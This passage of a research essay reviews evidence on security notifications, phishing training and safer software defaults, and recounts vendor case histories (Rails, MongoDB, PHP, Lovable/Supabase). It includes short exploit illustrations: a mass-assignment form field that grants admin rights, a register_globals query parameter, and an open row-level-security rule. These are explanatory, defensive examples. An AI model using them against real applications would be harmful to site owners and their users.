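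In another experiment from 2016, researchers sent the owners of vulnerable web applications 35,832 reports, but only 2,064 (5.8%) arrived. When an owner read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Even if every owner who received a report read it, 1,000 reports would lead to only about 23 repairs. After a month, 74.5% of the applications were still vulnerable. The reports can't explain most of the improvement in the other 25.5%, so a notification campaign needs a control group as much as a phishing trial does.

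*Didn't You Hear Me?*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, used a campaign covering more than 24,000 domains to investigate why warnings about security flaws may not lead to fixes. Spam filters stopped some messages, and recipients distrusted others, understandably, because they came from strangers asking them to act on a security problem. Some owners knew about the flaw and still hesitated to fix it. Contacting owners by phone or social media did not look more promising. It may not even be clear whom to contact about a hobbyist's server.

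An internet provider can reach its own customers more reliably. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a provider that restricted some customers' connections until they dealt with an insecure service. Of these customers, 87% fixed the problem, modestly more than the 76% of customers who only received an email from the provider. More than half of the customers who weren't notified also stopped being vulnerable, partly because such services often come and go by themselves.

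### Conditions under which education helped

In Lain and colleagues' trial, advice worked far better when people saw it before making a mistake than after. The company placed a warning above the simulated emails for two thirds of the participants. People clicked on about 10% of the emails without a warning, 3.6% of those with a short warning and 3.3% of those with a detailed warning that listed reasons. The small difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

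These warnings had an unrealistic advantage because the company put them only on simulated emails. Employees may even have learned that a warning meant the email was a test. In normal use, a filter would also flag harmless email, and the warnings would probably help less as false alarms became more common.

Lessons after a mistake may also help if they give people something specific to do. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised a person's chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

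The increase almost disappeared when the lesson urged people to report suspicious emails and discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts that phishing exploits. Pointing out the clues in the email slightly increased later clicking. The university did not assign the 17 lesson pages at random, so something else about those campaigns could explain the difference. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the data can't show whether even the best pages were better than no lesson.

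Training and warnings worked best when they came before people acted, were nearly always correct, and asked for one simple step. Server owners also had to trust the sender and know how to fix the problem. The same is true of an agent builder who gets a warning about an exposed server.

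## Measured effects of safer defaults and tools

A warning about an exposed server works only if it reaches the owner and the owner believes it and knows how to respond. A program that requires a login from the start makes this warning unnecessary. In *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) scanned the internet for administrative pages that let anyone in, to find out how often programs lack this protection.

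The researchers chose 25 popular open-source programs, five in each of five categories. The categories included notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code, and tools for managing clusters of servers. The owner of such a program can typically use its administrative page to run commands on the server, and if the page has no login, so can any stranger who finds it. Installing updates doesn't necessarily help, because the page is working as its makers intended. Of the 25 programs, nine were insecure by default, four had been insecure by default in older versions, and five were easy to misconfigure.

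On 3 June 2021 the researchers scanned about 3.5 billion internet addresses in 22 hours. They found 2.5 million servers running one of these 18 programs. Of those servers, 4,221 (less than 0.2%) were open to anyone, but the rate varied enormously between programs.

| Program | Default | Servers found | Share open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | Open | 893 | 73.6% |
| Hadoop | Open | 923 | 60.2% |
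| Nomad | Open | 1,231 | 59.2% |
| Zeppelin | Open | 1,033 | 7.9% |
| GoCD | Open | 587 | 6.1% |
| JupyterLab | Safe | 1,369 | 3.9% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Safe since 2016 | 9,549 | 3.3% |
| Jenkins | Safe since 2016 | 2,440 | 3.3% |
| Consul | Safe | 9,447 | 2.0% |
| phpMyAdmin | Safe | 184,968 | 0.21% |
| Kubernetes | Safe | 706,235 | 0.07% |
| Adminer | Safe since 2018 | 6,621 | 0.05% |

The table leaves out four website programs, which are open only until someone finishes installing them, and two programs with very few open servers.

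Every program in the table with more than 5% of its servers open had an insecure default. Karl and colleagues conclude that users rarely change defaults, even for critical security settings. The Hadoop and Nomad results fit that conclusion, but more than 90% of the Zeppelin and GoCD servers had a login, which means many owners had changed the default.

The scan also missed every copy kept off the internet, so Hadoop's 60% applies only to copies reachable from the internet, not to a typical installation. Docker's figure is probably too high even for exposed servers, because the researchers scanned only the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that Docker conventionally uses for unprotected connections, and not the one it uses for protected connections.

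Some of the insecure programs came with a warning. Nomad's documentation said it was "not secure-by-default", but 59% of its exposed servers were open. All eight servers running Polynote, a notebook program with a warning on its download page, were open too. But people who heeded the warnings may have kept their copies off the internet, so the scan can't show whether the warnings worked.

Karl and colleagues checked the 4,221 open servers every three hours for four weeks. By the end, 1,823 had gone offline or behind a firewall, and 139 were still online but no longer open. The other 2,259, more than half, were still open. Owners may not have secured all of the 139 themselves, because an attacker who completes someone else's website installation also locks out everyone else, including the owner.

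The team also ran an unprotected copy of each of the 18 programs as a decoy. Within four weeks, attackers had compromised seven of them, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. They broke into the Docker server in under seven hours and the Hadoop server in less than one, so a warning that reached a Hadoop owner a week after installation would probably have come too late.

### Programs that changed their default

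Different programs attract different owners, so a comparison between versions of the same program is more informative. Jupyter Notebook originally had no password. Version 4.3, released in December 2016, began generating a random one during installation. Karl and colleagues report that very old versions made up less than 5% of the Jupyter Notebook servers they found but 80% of the open ones. Taking 5% as the share of old versions, this implies:

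- **Old versions:** 250 open servers out of 477, or 52%.
- **Newer versions:** 63 open servers out of 9,072, or 0.7%.

A server running an old version was therefore about 75 times as likely to be open. However, the researchers write that most of the insecure notebooks were running releases from slightly after the change. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "very old" includes some of those later releases. If it does, the calculation partly compares neglected servers with maintained ones, and people who don't install updates may also fail to set passwords.

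Hadoop is a useful comparison because it never changed its default. Its open servers were spread fairly evenly across old and new releases. If owners had simply become more careful, Hadoop's newer releases should have looked safer too.

Many users also complained that the password kept them from opening notebooks they had used for years. A Stack Overflow question about the problem had more than 80,000 views, and its accepted answer began, "The following is very unsafe, but you can remove the password completely". JupyterLab also had a password by default, but 3.9% of its exposed servers were open because their owners had set an empty password.

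Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, had a similar change in 2016, when version 2.0 began creating an administrator account with a random password during installation. In the scan, 3.3% of Jenkins servers were open, compared with 6.1% for GoCD, a similar tool that was still open by default. The difference is much smaller than Jupyter's. The scan is also only a rough before-and-after test, because it took place on a single day, five years after the change, and the researchers don't break down the open Jenkins servers by version.

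Removing an unsafe option may work better than disabling it by default. The database management tool phpMyAdmin refuses empty passwords unless the owner enables them, while Adminer, a similar tool, has refused them altogether since 2018. The share of open servers was about four times as high for phpMyAdmin, although both shares were tiny.

However, a low rate doesn't prove that a new default worked. In 2017, the website program Joomla made it harder for strangers to hijack an unfinished installation, and 0.03% of its servers were open in 2021. WordPress had no such protection, yet its rate was 0.02%. Most people probably finish installing a website quickly, whichever program they use.

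New defaults also take years to reach everyone. Hundreds of Jupyter notebooks still had the old default more than four years after the change. Vendors that change an unsafe default late, as MongoDB did, likewise leave many old copies in use.

### Free certificates and encrypted websites

Changing a default is harder when the safe option costs money. A website that uses HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, needs a certificate. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one. The website's owner had to generate a key, prove control of the domain name, wait for the certificate and configure the server, often by copying commands from a tutorial. Installation alone often took administrators more than an hour, and they had to repeat the whole process about once a year.

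Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated most of the work of getting and maintaining them. Software on the server requests a certificate, proves control of the domain, installs the certificate and renews it. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewal. Around 200 hosting companies built the service into their products, so many of their customers got encryption without doing anything.

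Encrypted traffic then grew quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Firefox's share was lower, rising from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years, with little change since, according to ISRG (2025), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt. ISRG's 2019 annual report gives a starting figure of 39%, so the baseline is uncertain, but the share at least doubled on either figure.

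It is less clear how much of this growth Let's Encrypt caused. By January 2019 it had issued more of the certificates then in use than all other authorities combined, but they were mostly on small websites. Only 3.6% of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version relied on them, so Let's Encrypt can't have directly secured most of the new encrypted traffic. Of the 94,000 consistently popular sites that used it in 2019, 75% had previously used another authority, so they had encryption before adopting Let's Encrypt. Josh Aas, who runs ISRG, writes in *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025) that it "can't claim all the credit".

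Pressure from browsers is the main rival explanation. According to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 popular sites over the same period:

| Date | Sites without encryption | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | Not yet available |
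| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

About three quarters of the fall in unencrypted sites came before 2018, so the label can't have directly caused that part. But Google had announced its plans to add the label in 2016, and some owners may have acted early to avoid it.

Encryption has lagged on private websites, such as a home router's settings page or a company's internal pages, where certificates are still hard to get because the same private address can refer to different machines on different networks. Thompson and colleagues found that 84% of page visits in Chrome on Linux were encrypted, but nearly 97% were when they excluded private sites. Owners of private sites also have less reason to encrypt, since an attacker must already be on the same network, so the gap doesn't measure only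 the effect of certificates being hard to get.

Automation also made expired certificates less common, which are among the harmless mistakes that teach people to ignore browser warnings. Before Let's Encrypt, owners let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse. In 2019, 2.2% of the popular sites using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all encrypted sites. The service doesn't prevent phishing, because its certificates prove only that someone controls a domain name, and a criminal can control one too.

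Once nearly all public sites had encryption, Google could change Chrome's default. In October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. The "Not Secure" label had been easy to miss, and it appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data.

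Google tried to keep Chrome's warnings about unencrypted sites infrequent enough that people wouldn't turn them off. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites a user visits regularly, and by default it doesn't warn about private sites. In a trial that Thompson and colleagues describe, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. The feature had been optional since 2022 (Oberoi, 2026, *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*). Turning it on by default sooner would have produced more warnings, because more sites were still unencrypted.

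### Encrypted messages

Email encryption had been available as an option since the early 1990s, but people had to obtain and manage keys, which most participants in Whitten and Tygar's experiment could not do. In *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022), Stransky, Wiese and colleagues found that only 0.06% of the emails they studied at a German university were encrypted.

In April 2016, when WhatsApp had more than a billion users, it finished switching on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The app creates and exchanges the keys, so people never have to decide whether to encrypt or whose key to use. Encryption had been optional or unavailable, but after the change practically everyone with an up-to-date version of the app used it.

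Much of this difference arose because WhatsApp supplied the app at both ends of a conversation and could update both. Email passes between thousands of providers and many competing programs, and a sender can't encrypt a message to someone who has no key. The comparison supports automatic encryption as a design, but it doesn't show that one email company could have achieved the same result by changing a setting.

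WhatsApp's default end-to-end encryption did not cover the chat backups that many people kept in cloud storage. WhatsApp did not offer end-to-end encryption for those backups until 2021, and even then users had to turn it on.

### Two-step login

Two-step login adds a second factor to the password, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Google offered it as an option for years, but in January 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it.

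In 2021 Google began automatically enrolling people in two-step verification. In February 2022 it reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that compromises of their accounts had fallen by 50%. Google started with people whose accounts already had suitable backup information, such as a recovery phone number, rather than choosing people at random. It did not explain how it calculated the reduction. The result is plausible, but a company's summary of its own project is weaker evidence than a trial.

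Since late 2019, Microsoft has turned on "security defaults", a group of settings that includes two-step login, for new business customers. Microsoft reported in 2022 that organisations using them had 80% fewer compromises than its customers overall. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the organisations. For example, new customers may be smaller and less attractive to attackers, and organisations with complicated old systems are more likely to have turned the defaults off.

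Microsoft's defaults also block older ways of signing in, which some email programs and office scanners still needed. Administrators could only turn off the defaults all together, so one who did so to keep a scanner working also removed the two-step requirement. A default that allowed a narrow exception would have preserved more protection.

Two-step login can also lock out the account's owner. In an experiment Google described in 2019, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked to prove their identity. This helps explain why Google first enrolled people who had backup information. It also means the 50% figure is a poor guide to what would happen if a company enrolled everyone at once.

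During 2023, GitHub began requiring two-step login for people who contribute code, and it reported that 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year had complied. That is a large effect on behaviour, especially compared with Google's uptake when two-step login was optional. But GitHub's figure doesn't measure how many break-ins the requirement prevented.

### Blocking leaked keys

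Programs often use secret keys to access paid services or databases. If a programmer publishes code that contains a key, anyone who finds the key may be able to use it. GitHub said it detected more than a million leaked secrets in public projects in the first eight weeks of 2024.

That February, GitHub began making "push protection" the default for public projects. It checks code as a programmer uploads it and blocks the upload if it recognises a key. Programmers can then remove the key or override the block. They don't have to notice the mistake themselves, and they can fix it before the key becomes public, while removing it still solves the problem.

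GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, counted 23.8 million new leaks on public GitHub in 2024, 25% more than in 2023. People may have published more code, and leaks might have risen faster without the block, so the increase doesn't show that the block failed. But GitHub's check works best on keys with a recognisable format and can miss ordinary passwords, which can look like any other text. A fair test would compare leaks of the kinds of key that GitHub blocks with leaks of the kinds it doesn't, before and after the change.

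### A language that prevents memory errors

Programmers have traditionally written operating systems in C and C++, where a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. An attacker can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of a device. Rust, a newer language, has rules that prevent most of these mistakes. Its compiler (the software that turns code into a working program) rejects code that breaks these rules, so the programmer finds out about the mistake before anyone can use the program.

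Google adopted Rust for new parts of Android without rewriting all the old code. Google (2022) reported that about 21% of the new C, C++ and Rust code in Android 13 was Rust, and that it had not yet found a memory-safety flaw in any of Android's Rust code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws in Android as a whole fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 their share of all Android flaws fell below 20% for the first time. The share had been above 70% in 2019.

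Vander Stoep also compares the number of flaws per line. Android had about five million lines of Rust and one potential memory-safety flaw, which Google fixed before release:

1 flaw ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 flaws per million lines.

Google's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 flaws per million lines, 5,000 times the rate in Rust. The Rust rate is imprecise because it is based on one flaw, but even if Google had missed five others, it would still be more than 800 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

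Rust lets programmers turn off some protections in sections marked "unsafe", which is sometimes necessary for tasks such as controlling hardware. These sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If they were as error-prone as C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws, but Google had found only one. Others may still be undiscovered, since much of the Rust code is newer and researchers have had less time to examine it.

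Changes other than the language could also have reduced flaws. Google used other defences, including a memory manager called Scudo that would have stopped attackers from exploiting the Rust flaw. Old C and C++ code may have become safer as programmers repaired it. Google didn't assign languages to projects at random, so engineers may have used Rust for work that was easier to get right. These explanations could account for part of the fall in the total number of flaws, but they could hardly explain a difference of several hundred times in flaws per line of code.

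Jupyter's password slowed some users down, but Vander Stoep reports that Rust, a safer tool, sped up programmers at Google. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google was also about a quarter as likely to have to undo medium and large Rust changes. Many of the same developers worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though they may have used them for different tasks.

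The 2025 share may be a poor guide to 2026, because AI has changed how researchers find flaws. Android's November update alone fixed more than 200 flaws of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Google's analysis found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). The share of memory errors could rise if AI turns up many old ones, even if programmers are adding fewer new ones, or fall if AI mainly finds other kinds of flaw, even if memory safety hasn't improved.

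### Compared with training

The phishing lessons in San Diego lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, to about 10%, a relative reduction of roughly 15%. Safer defaults and tools are mostly associated with much larger reductions.

| Outcome | Relative reduction | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on simulated phishing after lessons | About 15% | Random assignment |
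| Compromised Google accounts with automatic two-step login | 50% | Google's own figure, method unpublished |
| Popular websites without encryption, 2015–2019 | 67% | The same sites over time |
| Memory-safety flaws in Android, 2019–2024 | More than 75% | Android before and after |
| Open Jupyter Notebook servers, old versus newer versions | Up to 99% | Different owners on the same day |

These percentages measure different kinds of benefit. A click on a simulated email harms nobody, a compromised account is an actual break-in, and an unencrypted website may never be attacked.

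The comparison is also unfair to training because only the modest result for phishing lessons comes from a randomised trial. Before-and-after studies can make training look as effective as the other measures. KnowBe4 claims a 79% reduction from training, close to Microsoft's 80% for its security defaults. Anyone who dismisses KnowBe4's figure because it comes from a vendor and lacks a control group should be cautious about Microsoft's too.

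There are still good reasons to expect more from tools. In a randomised experiment by Acar and colleagues, simplified libraries eliminated two encryption mistakes that were common with PyCrypto. The Android result shows the same pattern on a much larger scale, and its mechanism is known. Defaults also reach people who don't finish lessons, including most of the San Diego employees.

However, tools help less when people can override them and have a reason to. A Jupyter user can set an empty password, and a programmer can bypass GitHub's block. Education may be more useful in these cases, because it can focus on a few decisions the tool can't make. For example, Google still trains its Rust programmers and is adding a course on the 4% of code where the language's usual protections don't fully apply.

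## Case histories of software makers that held developers responsible

A safer default helps only once the software's maker ships it. Makers who think an unsafe setting is the developer's responsibility have little reason to change it, so blame could slow safe practice even if no developer feels ashamed. The makers of Ruby on Rails, MongoDB, PHP and Lovable told developers that it was up to them to use the product safely. All four products later became safer, some much faster than others.

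### Ruby on Rails and the extra form field

Ruby on Rails is a free framework for building websites. It let a developer save everything a visitor entered in a form with one line:

```ruby
user.update_attributes(params[:user])
```

This is called mass assignment. Suppose the form asks for a name and an email address, but the database also records whether each user is an administrator. A visitor called Ana can add a field to the request before sending it:

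```
user[name]=Ana&user[email]=ana@example.com&user[admin]=true
```

Rails would save all three values and make Ana an administrator. She wouldn't need to see the database to try this, because Rails developers follow shared naming conventions that make names like "admin" and "owner" easy to guess, as Tuts+'s *Mass Assignment, Rails, and You* points out. Developers could prevent the attack by listing the fields a visitor may change, but an application without the list worked normally and accepted every field a visitor sent.

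Rails developers had discussed the problem for years. In the mailing-list thread *Looks like cattr_accessors, defined for ActiveRecord::Base can be set* (January 2007), one developer responded to a related bug report by suggesting the existing protection. Another called the bug "a likely security issue in most Rails apps" and suggested a safe default. In a later thread, *redesigning mass attribute assignment (activerecord 3.0?)*, someone complained that developers hardly used the protection and didn't know their applications were vulnerable.

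In early March 2012 the programmer Egor Homakov asked the Rails project to force developers to list the fields that a web request could set. *Mass Assignment Vulnerability* (Homakov, 2012) reports that he asked a few friends who used Rails, and none of them wrote such a list. The maintainers closed his request, saying that securing an application was its developer's responsibility.

Homakov then used the flaw against GitHub, which ran on Rails and hosted the Rails code. On 4 March he added a field to GitHub's form for uploading a public key, so that the site attached his key to an account that could change Rails. He used the key to add a harmless file to the project. GitHub fixed its form the same day and briefly suspended him.

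The break-in undermined the maintainers' argument. The developer peternixey wrote that nothing could better illustrate the vulnerable defaults than the compromise of "one of the best Rails teams in the world". If GitHub's engineers could miss the protection, an ordinary developer would miss it too. A just culture applies the same reasoning in its substitution test, which excuses an individual if peers would have made the same mistake.

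Rails 3.2.3 came out on 30 March, 26 days after the break-in and more than five years after the 2007 thread. It made the list compulsory in new applications, but owners of existing ones had to change a setting themselves. In 2013, Rails 4 replaced the old protection with Strong Parameters, which rejects mass assignment from a form unless the developer has named the permitted fields. makandra's *Rails 3* describes two database commands that bypassed Strong Parameters until Rails fixed them in 2014.

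### MongoDB and the open databases

MongoDB is a database that developers could install and start using within minutes. It did not require a password by default, and early versions accepted connections from any computer that could reach the server. This was fairly safe on a laptop behind a home router, but anyone on the internet could read or delete the data on a rented server with a public address.

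By early 2012, a user had asked the company to make MongoDB accept, by default, only connections from the machine it was running on. The main Linux packages had this default from version 2.6, released in April 2014, but other ways of installing MongoDB still left it open to connections from other machines. In 2015, researchers scanning the internet still found tens of thousands of open databases.

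Around the end of 2016, attackers began deleting the contents of such databases and leaving ransom notes. They initially demanded 0.2 bitcoin, worth about $200 at the time. By mid-January 2017 they had hit more than 20,000 databases. Some attackers had not kept a copy of the data, so victims who paid them got nothing back.

MongoDB responded that customers could prevent the attacks by correctly using the product's built-in protections, and directed them to its security documentation. This was true, but customers had to know they needed protection. After another wave of attacks that September, the company said its next version would accept only local connections however people installed it. That version, 3.6, came out in late 2017, nearly six years after the early request.

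MongoDB had therefore blamed customers for a problem it had already partly fixed. The ransom attacks may have sped up the rest of the change, but they can't have caused the part made in 2014. The company also left passwords optional, so an owner who opens the database to other machines can still forget to set one.

### PHP and its programmers

PHP is a language for building web pages. It is popular with beginners because a few lines of code can produce a working page. Other programmers have long mocked it as a language for amateurs and blamed its users for the insecure sites they built.

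One of its features, later controlled by a setting called register_globals, turned every value in a web request into a variable in the program. Consider this code:

```php
if (password_is_correct()) { $admin = true; }
if ($admin) { show_customer_records(); }
```

A visitor who added `?admin=1` to the page's address would create the variable `$admin` before the code ran and see the records without a password. The programmer could prevent this by starting the code with `$admin = false`, but it looked complete without that line and passed any ordinary test.

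PHP's maintainers wrote in the manual that the register_globals setting was not insecure in itself and that the danger came from misusing it. They nevertheless turned it off by default in PHP 4.2, released in April 2002. The security researcher Shaun Clowes had described in 2001 how attackers could exploit such features. Many older programs stopped working after the change, so web hosting companies often turned the setting back on. The maintainers did not remove it until PHP 5.4, in March 2012.

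Storing passwords securely in PHP was also harder than it needed to be. The language had a function for it, but programmers had to choose a method and supply a correctly formatted salt, and many copied simpler, weaker code from a tutorial instead. Anthony Ferrara, a PHP contributor, proposed a simpler replacement in 2012, arguing that it would get more programmers to store passwords securely. PHP 5.5 included it the next year. The new function chooses a strong method and creates the salt itself, and since PHP 8 it has ignored any salt the programmer supplies.

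Ferrara treated widespread mistakes as a reason to simplify the tool, not as a reason for mockery. Evidence that ridicule had a similar effect is hard to find. The best-known attack on the language, an essay called *PHP: a fractal of bad design*, appeared in April 2012, a month after PHP had removed register_globals, so it can't have prompted that change.

### Lovable and the readable tables

Lovable is a Swedish vibe-coding company. Many of the applications its customers build store their data in Supabase, a database service, and the code in the visitor's browser contacts the database directly, using a key that is public by design. The database must therefore restrict what each visitor can see, which it does through row-level security.

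Suppose a shop has a table of orders:

| user_id | item | address |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lamp | 4 Hill Road |
| Ben | Chair | 9 Mill Lane |

Without row-level security, a stranger who can query the table and asks for everything gets both addresses. The shop needs a rule like this one, adapted from an example by Supabase:

```sql
alter table orders enable row level security;
create policy "read own orders" on orders
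  for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The last line compares the logged-in person's identity with each row's owner, so Ana sees only the lamp. If the developer instead writes `using (true)` and leaves out the restriction to logged-in people, the table still has a rule, but the stranger gets every row again.

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, found that he could read the user table of Linkable, a site built with Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that Lovable denied the problem on Twitter, then deleted its posts and the Linkable site. Palmer and a colleague checked 1,645 applications in Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate access rules in 170 of them, about 10%. They emailed Lovable on 21 March, and it acknowledged the message three days later but did not otherwise reply.

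Palmer's employer stood to gain from the criticism, but another engineer found the same flaw independently. On 14 April, that engineer posted that he had collected home addresses, personal debts and secret keys from several showcased sites in 47 minutes. Ten days later, Lovable released a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any rule, so the rule `using (true)` would have passed.

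Lovable gave its customers conflicting messages. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes an April 2025 thread in which the company called applications built with its service "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". In the same thread, the company promised to keep them secure even if customers knew nothing about security, but advised a human security review for sensitive data. Someone who knows nothing about security can't do that review and may not realise that email addresses are sensitive.

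Palmer had the flaw entered in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 29 May. The original record contained no reply from Lovable. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) dates the company's objection to August. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) now marks the flaw as disputed because "each individual customer of the Lovable platform accepts a responsibility" for protecting the application's data.

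Lovable has a reasonable point about liability, since, as Albergotti notes, website owners rather than the makers of their tools have traditionally been liable for security. He thinks Lovable could fairly have told customers this, but objected that it had also promised them security. The design also left little room for error because it gave visitors direct access to the database. Alex Stamos, security chief at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that the best practice is to put a program between the two. Stamos accepted that developers can make direct access safe, but said their chances of getting it right were "extremely low".

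Lovable still held this position in 2026. After a researcher found an education application that exposed more than 18,000 user records, the company said that it offered a free scan before publication, but that it was up to the developer whether to act on the results, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*.

It also kept changing the product. On 1 June 2026, Lovable (2026) announced that a scan would run automatically before every publication. Its documentation now lists a check for rules that let everyone in, which answers Palmer's criticism of the original scan. Customers can still publish with critical problems unless an administrator has blocked this. The block is on by default in new Enterprise workspaces, but hobbyists, who probably need it more than large companies do, have to find the setting.

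Supabase made a bigger change. By default, each new table in the main part of a database had been reachable from the internet as soon as someone created it. The company explained in *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) that when it launched, a person reviewed each change and turned on row-level security, but that AI agents now create many tables without such a review. On 30 May 2026, 14 months after Palmer's discovery, it began requiring explicit permission to expose new tables in new projects. It planned to extend this to existing projects on 30 October, though tables already in use would keep their access.

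The new default could still fail to protect AI-built applications. If an application can't reach a table, Supabase returns an error with the exact command that would grant access, partly so that AI agents can correct themselves. If an agent uses that command to give anonymous visitors access without turning on row-level security, they can read the whole table again.

It's too early to tell how much these changes helped. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase and found that 7,403, or 21%, sent database entries with email addresses to visitors who had not logged in. The projects came from web archives dating from December 2025 to September 2026, so many may predate the changes. The 21% also doesn't show that the problem got worse after Palmer's scan, which used a different method. Some of the addresses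 may have been meant to be public. The problem isn't limited to Lovable. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 vibe-coded applications and found that broken access control was among the main flaws.

### Other reasons for the delay

The delays varied widely. In this table they run from an early known warning, so the true delay may be longer.

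| Product | Early warning | Safer default | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails | January 2007 | March 2012, new applications only | 5 years |
| MongoDB | Early 2012 | April 2014 for the main Linux packages, late 2017 for all versions | 2 years, or nearly 6 |
| PHP (register_globals) | 2001 | April 2002, with removal in March 2012 | About 1 year, or nearly 11 |
| Lovable | March 2025 | May 2026, through Supabase | 14 months |

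Backward compatibility is a good explanation for PHP's slow removal of register_globals, because programs broke when the setting was off. It also gave MongoDB a reason to hesitate, since a database that accepts only local connections stops working for an application on another server. But it doesn't explain why the Rails maintainers took five years to change their default. In 2012 they avoided breaking existing applications by changing the default only for new ones, and they could have done the same in 2007.

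Rails and PHP also relied heavily on volunteers, who can't fix everything people ask for. This could explain why PHP had no simple password function until someone offered to write one. The explanation is less convincing for Rails, because the immediate fix was small. A developer in another thread, *Mass Assignment Vulnerability*, had proposed a single line of code that would force everyone to list permitted fields. MongoDB and Lovable had paid staff, yet MongoDB took years to act and Lovable took months.

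Commercial pressure is a better explanation for those two companies. MongoDB attracted developers partly because it was easy to start using, and requiring a password or refusing connections would have made it harder. Lovable reached $10 million in annual recurring revenue within two months with 15 employees, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. A team that small may have been too busy to redesign how its applications reach their data, but that excuse became weaker once the company raised $330 million in December 2025. Commercial pressure can also favour security, because large customers often demand it. That may be why Lovable gave Enterprise workspaces the stricter default.

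### When public embarrassment worked

Rails is the clearest case in which embarrassment sped up a repair. Years of polite suggestions had not persuaded the maintainers to change the default, but they changed it within 26 days of Homakov's public break-in. The break-in embarrassed the maintainers and one of the most prominent companies using their framework, rather than a beginner who had forgotten a line of code.

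Lovable had a similar experience in April 2026. A mistake that February had let other users read the chats in public projects, where customers sometimes pasted passwords and keys. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* describes a researcher who said he had reported the exposure privately on 3 March and found older projects still open 48 days later. Lovable admitted that the outside firm handling such reports had closed them because it thought the access was intended. The company made the chats private again after the researcher went public, and said it did so immediately.

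Lovense, which makes internet-connected sex toys, said it would need 14 months to fully repair flaws that exposed users' email addresses and let attackers take over accounts. This was partly because a faster repair would cut off people with older versions of its app. In July 2025, after a public backlash, it released fixes in two days, according to ThaiCERT's *Lovense Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Hijack Accounts and Expose User Emails*. This suggests that makers can exaggerate how hard it is to keep supporting older versions.

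Publicity about a flaw embarrasses the company and also alerts attackers, so even a company that doesn't mind the embarrassment has reason to hurry. A hurried repair may be a poor one, as with the scan Lovable released ten days after the engineer's post.

Embarrassed makers, like shamed employees, can also get angry or defensive. Lovense reportedly considered suing the person who disclosed its flaws. Public pressure seems to work best when it identifies a specific fault the maker can fix, which general mockery of PHP and its programmers did not do.

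### Did blame cause the delay?

Rails is the most direct evidence that holding developers responsible delayed safer defaults, because its maintainers gave that responsibility as their reason for rejecting one. However, they changed the default less than a month after refusing. One reply in a 2007 thread is not enough to show that the same belief held the project back for the five years before the refusal.

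In the other cases, the order of events is weaker evidence that blaming customers delayed fixes. MongoDB made its statement after it had started to change its packages, and Lovable formally objected five months after Palmer's first report. The delay may instead have caused the blame, since companies may blame customers because they haven't yet fixed a problem or because they fear being sued. PHP's maintainers turned off register_globals while insisting that programmers were misusing it. Supabase (2026) likewise wrote, in a January 2026 post about its safer defaults, that the security of applications "remains the responsibility of each customer".

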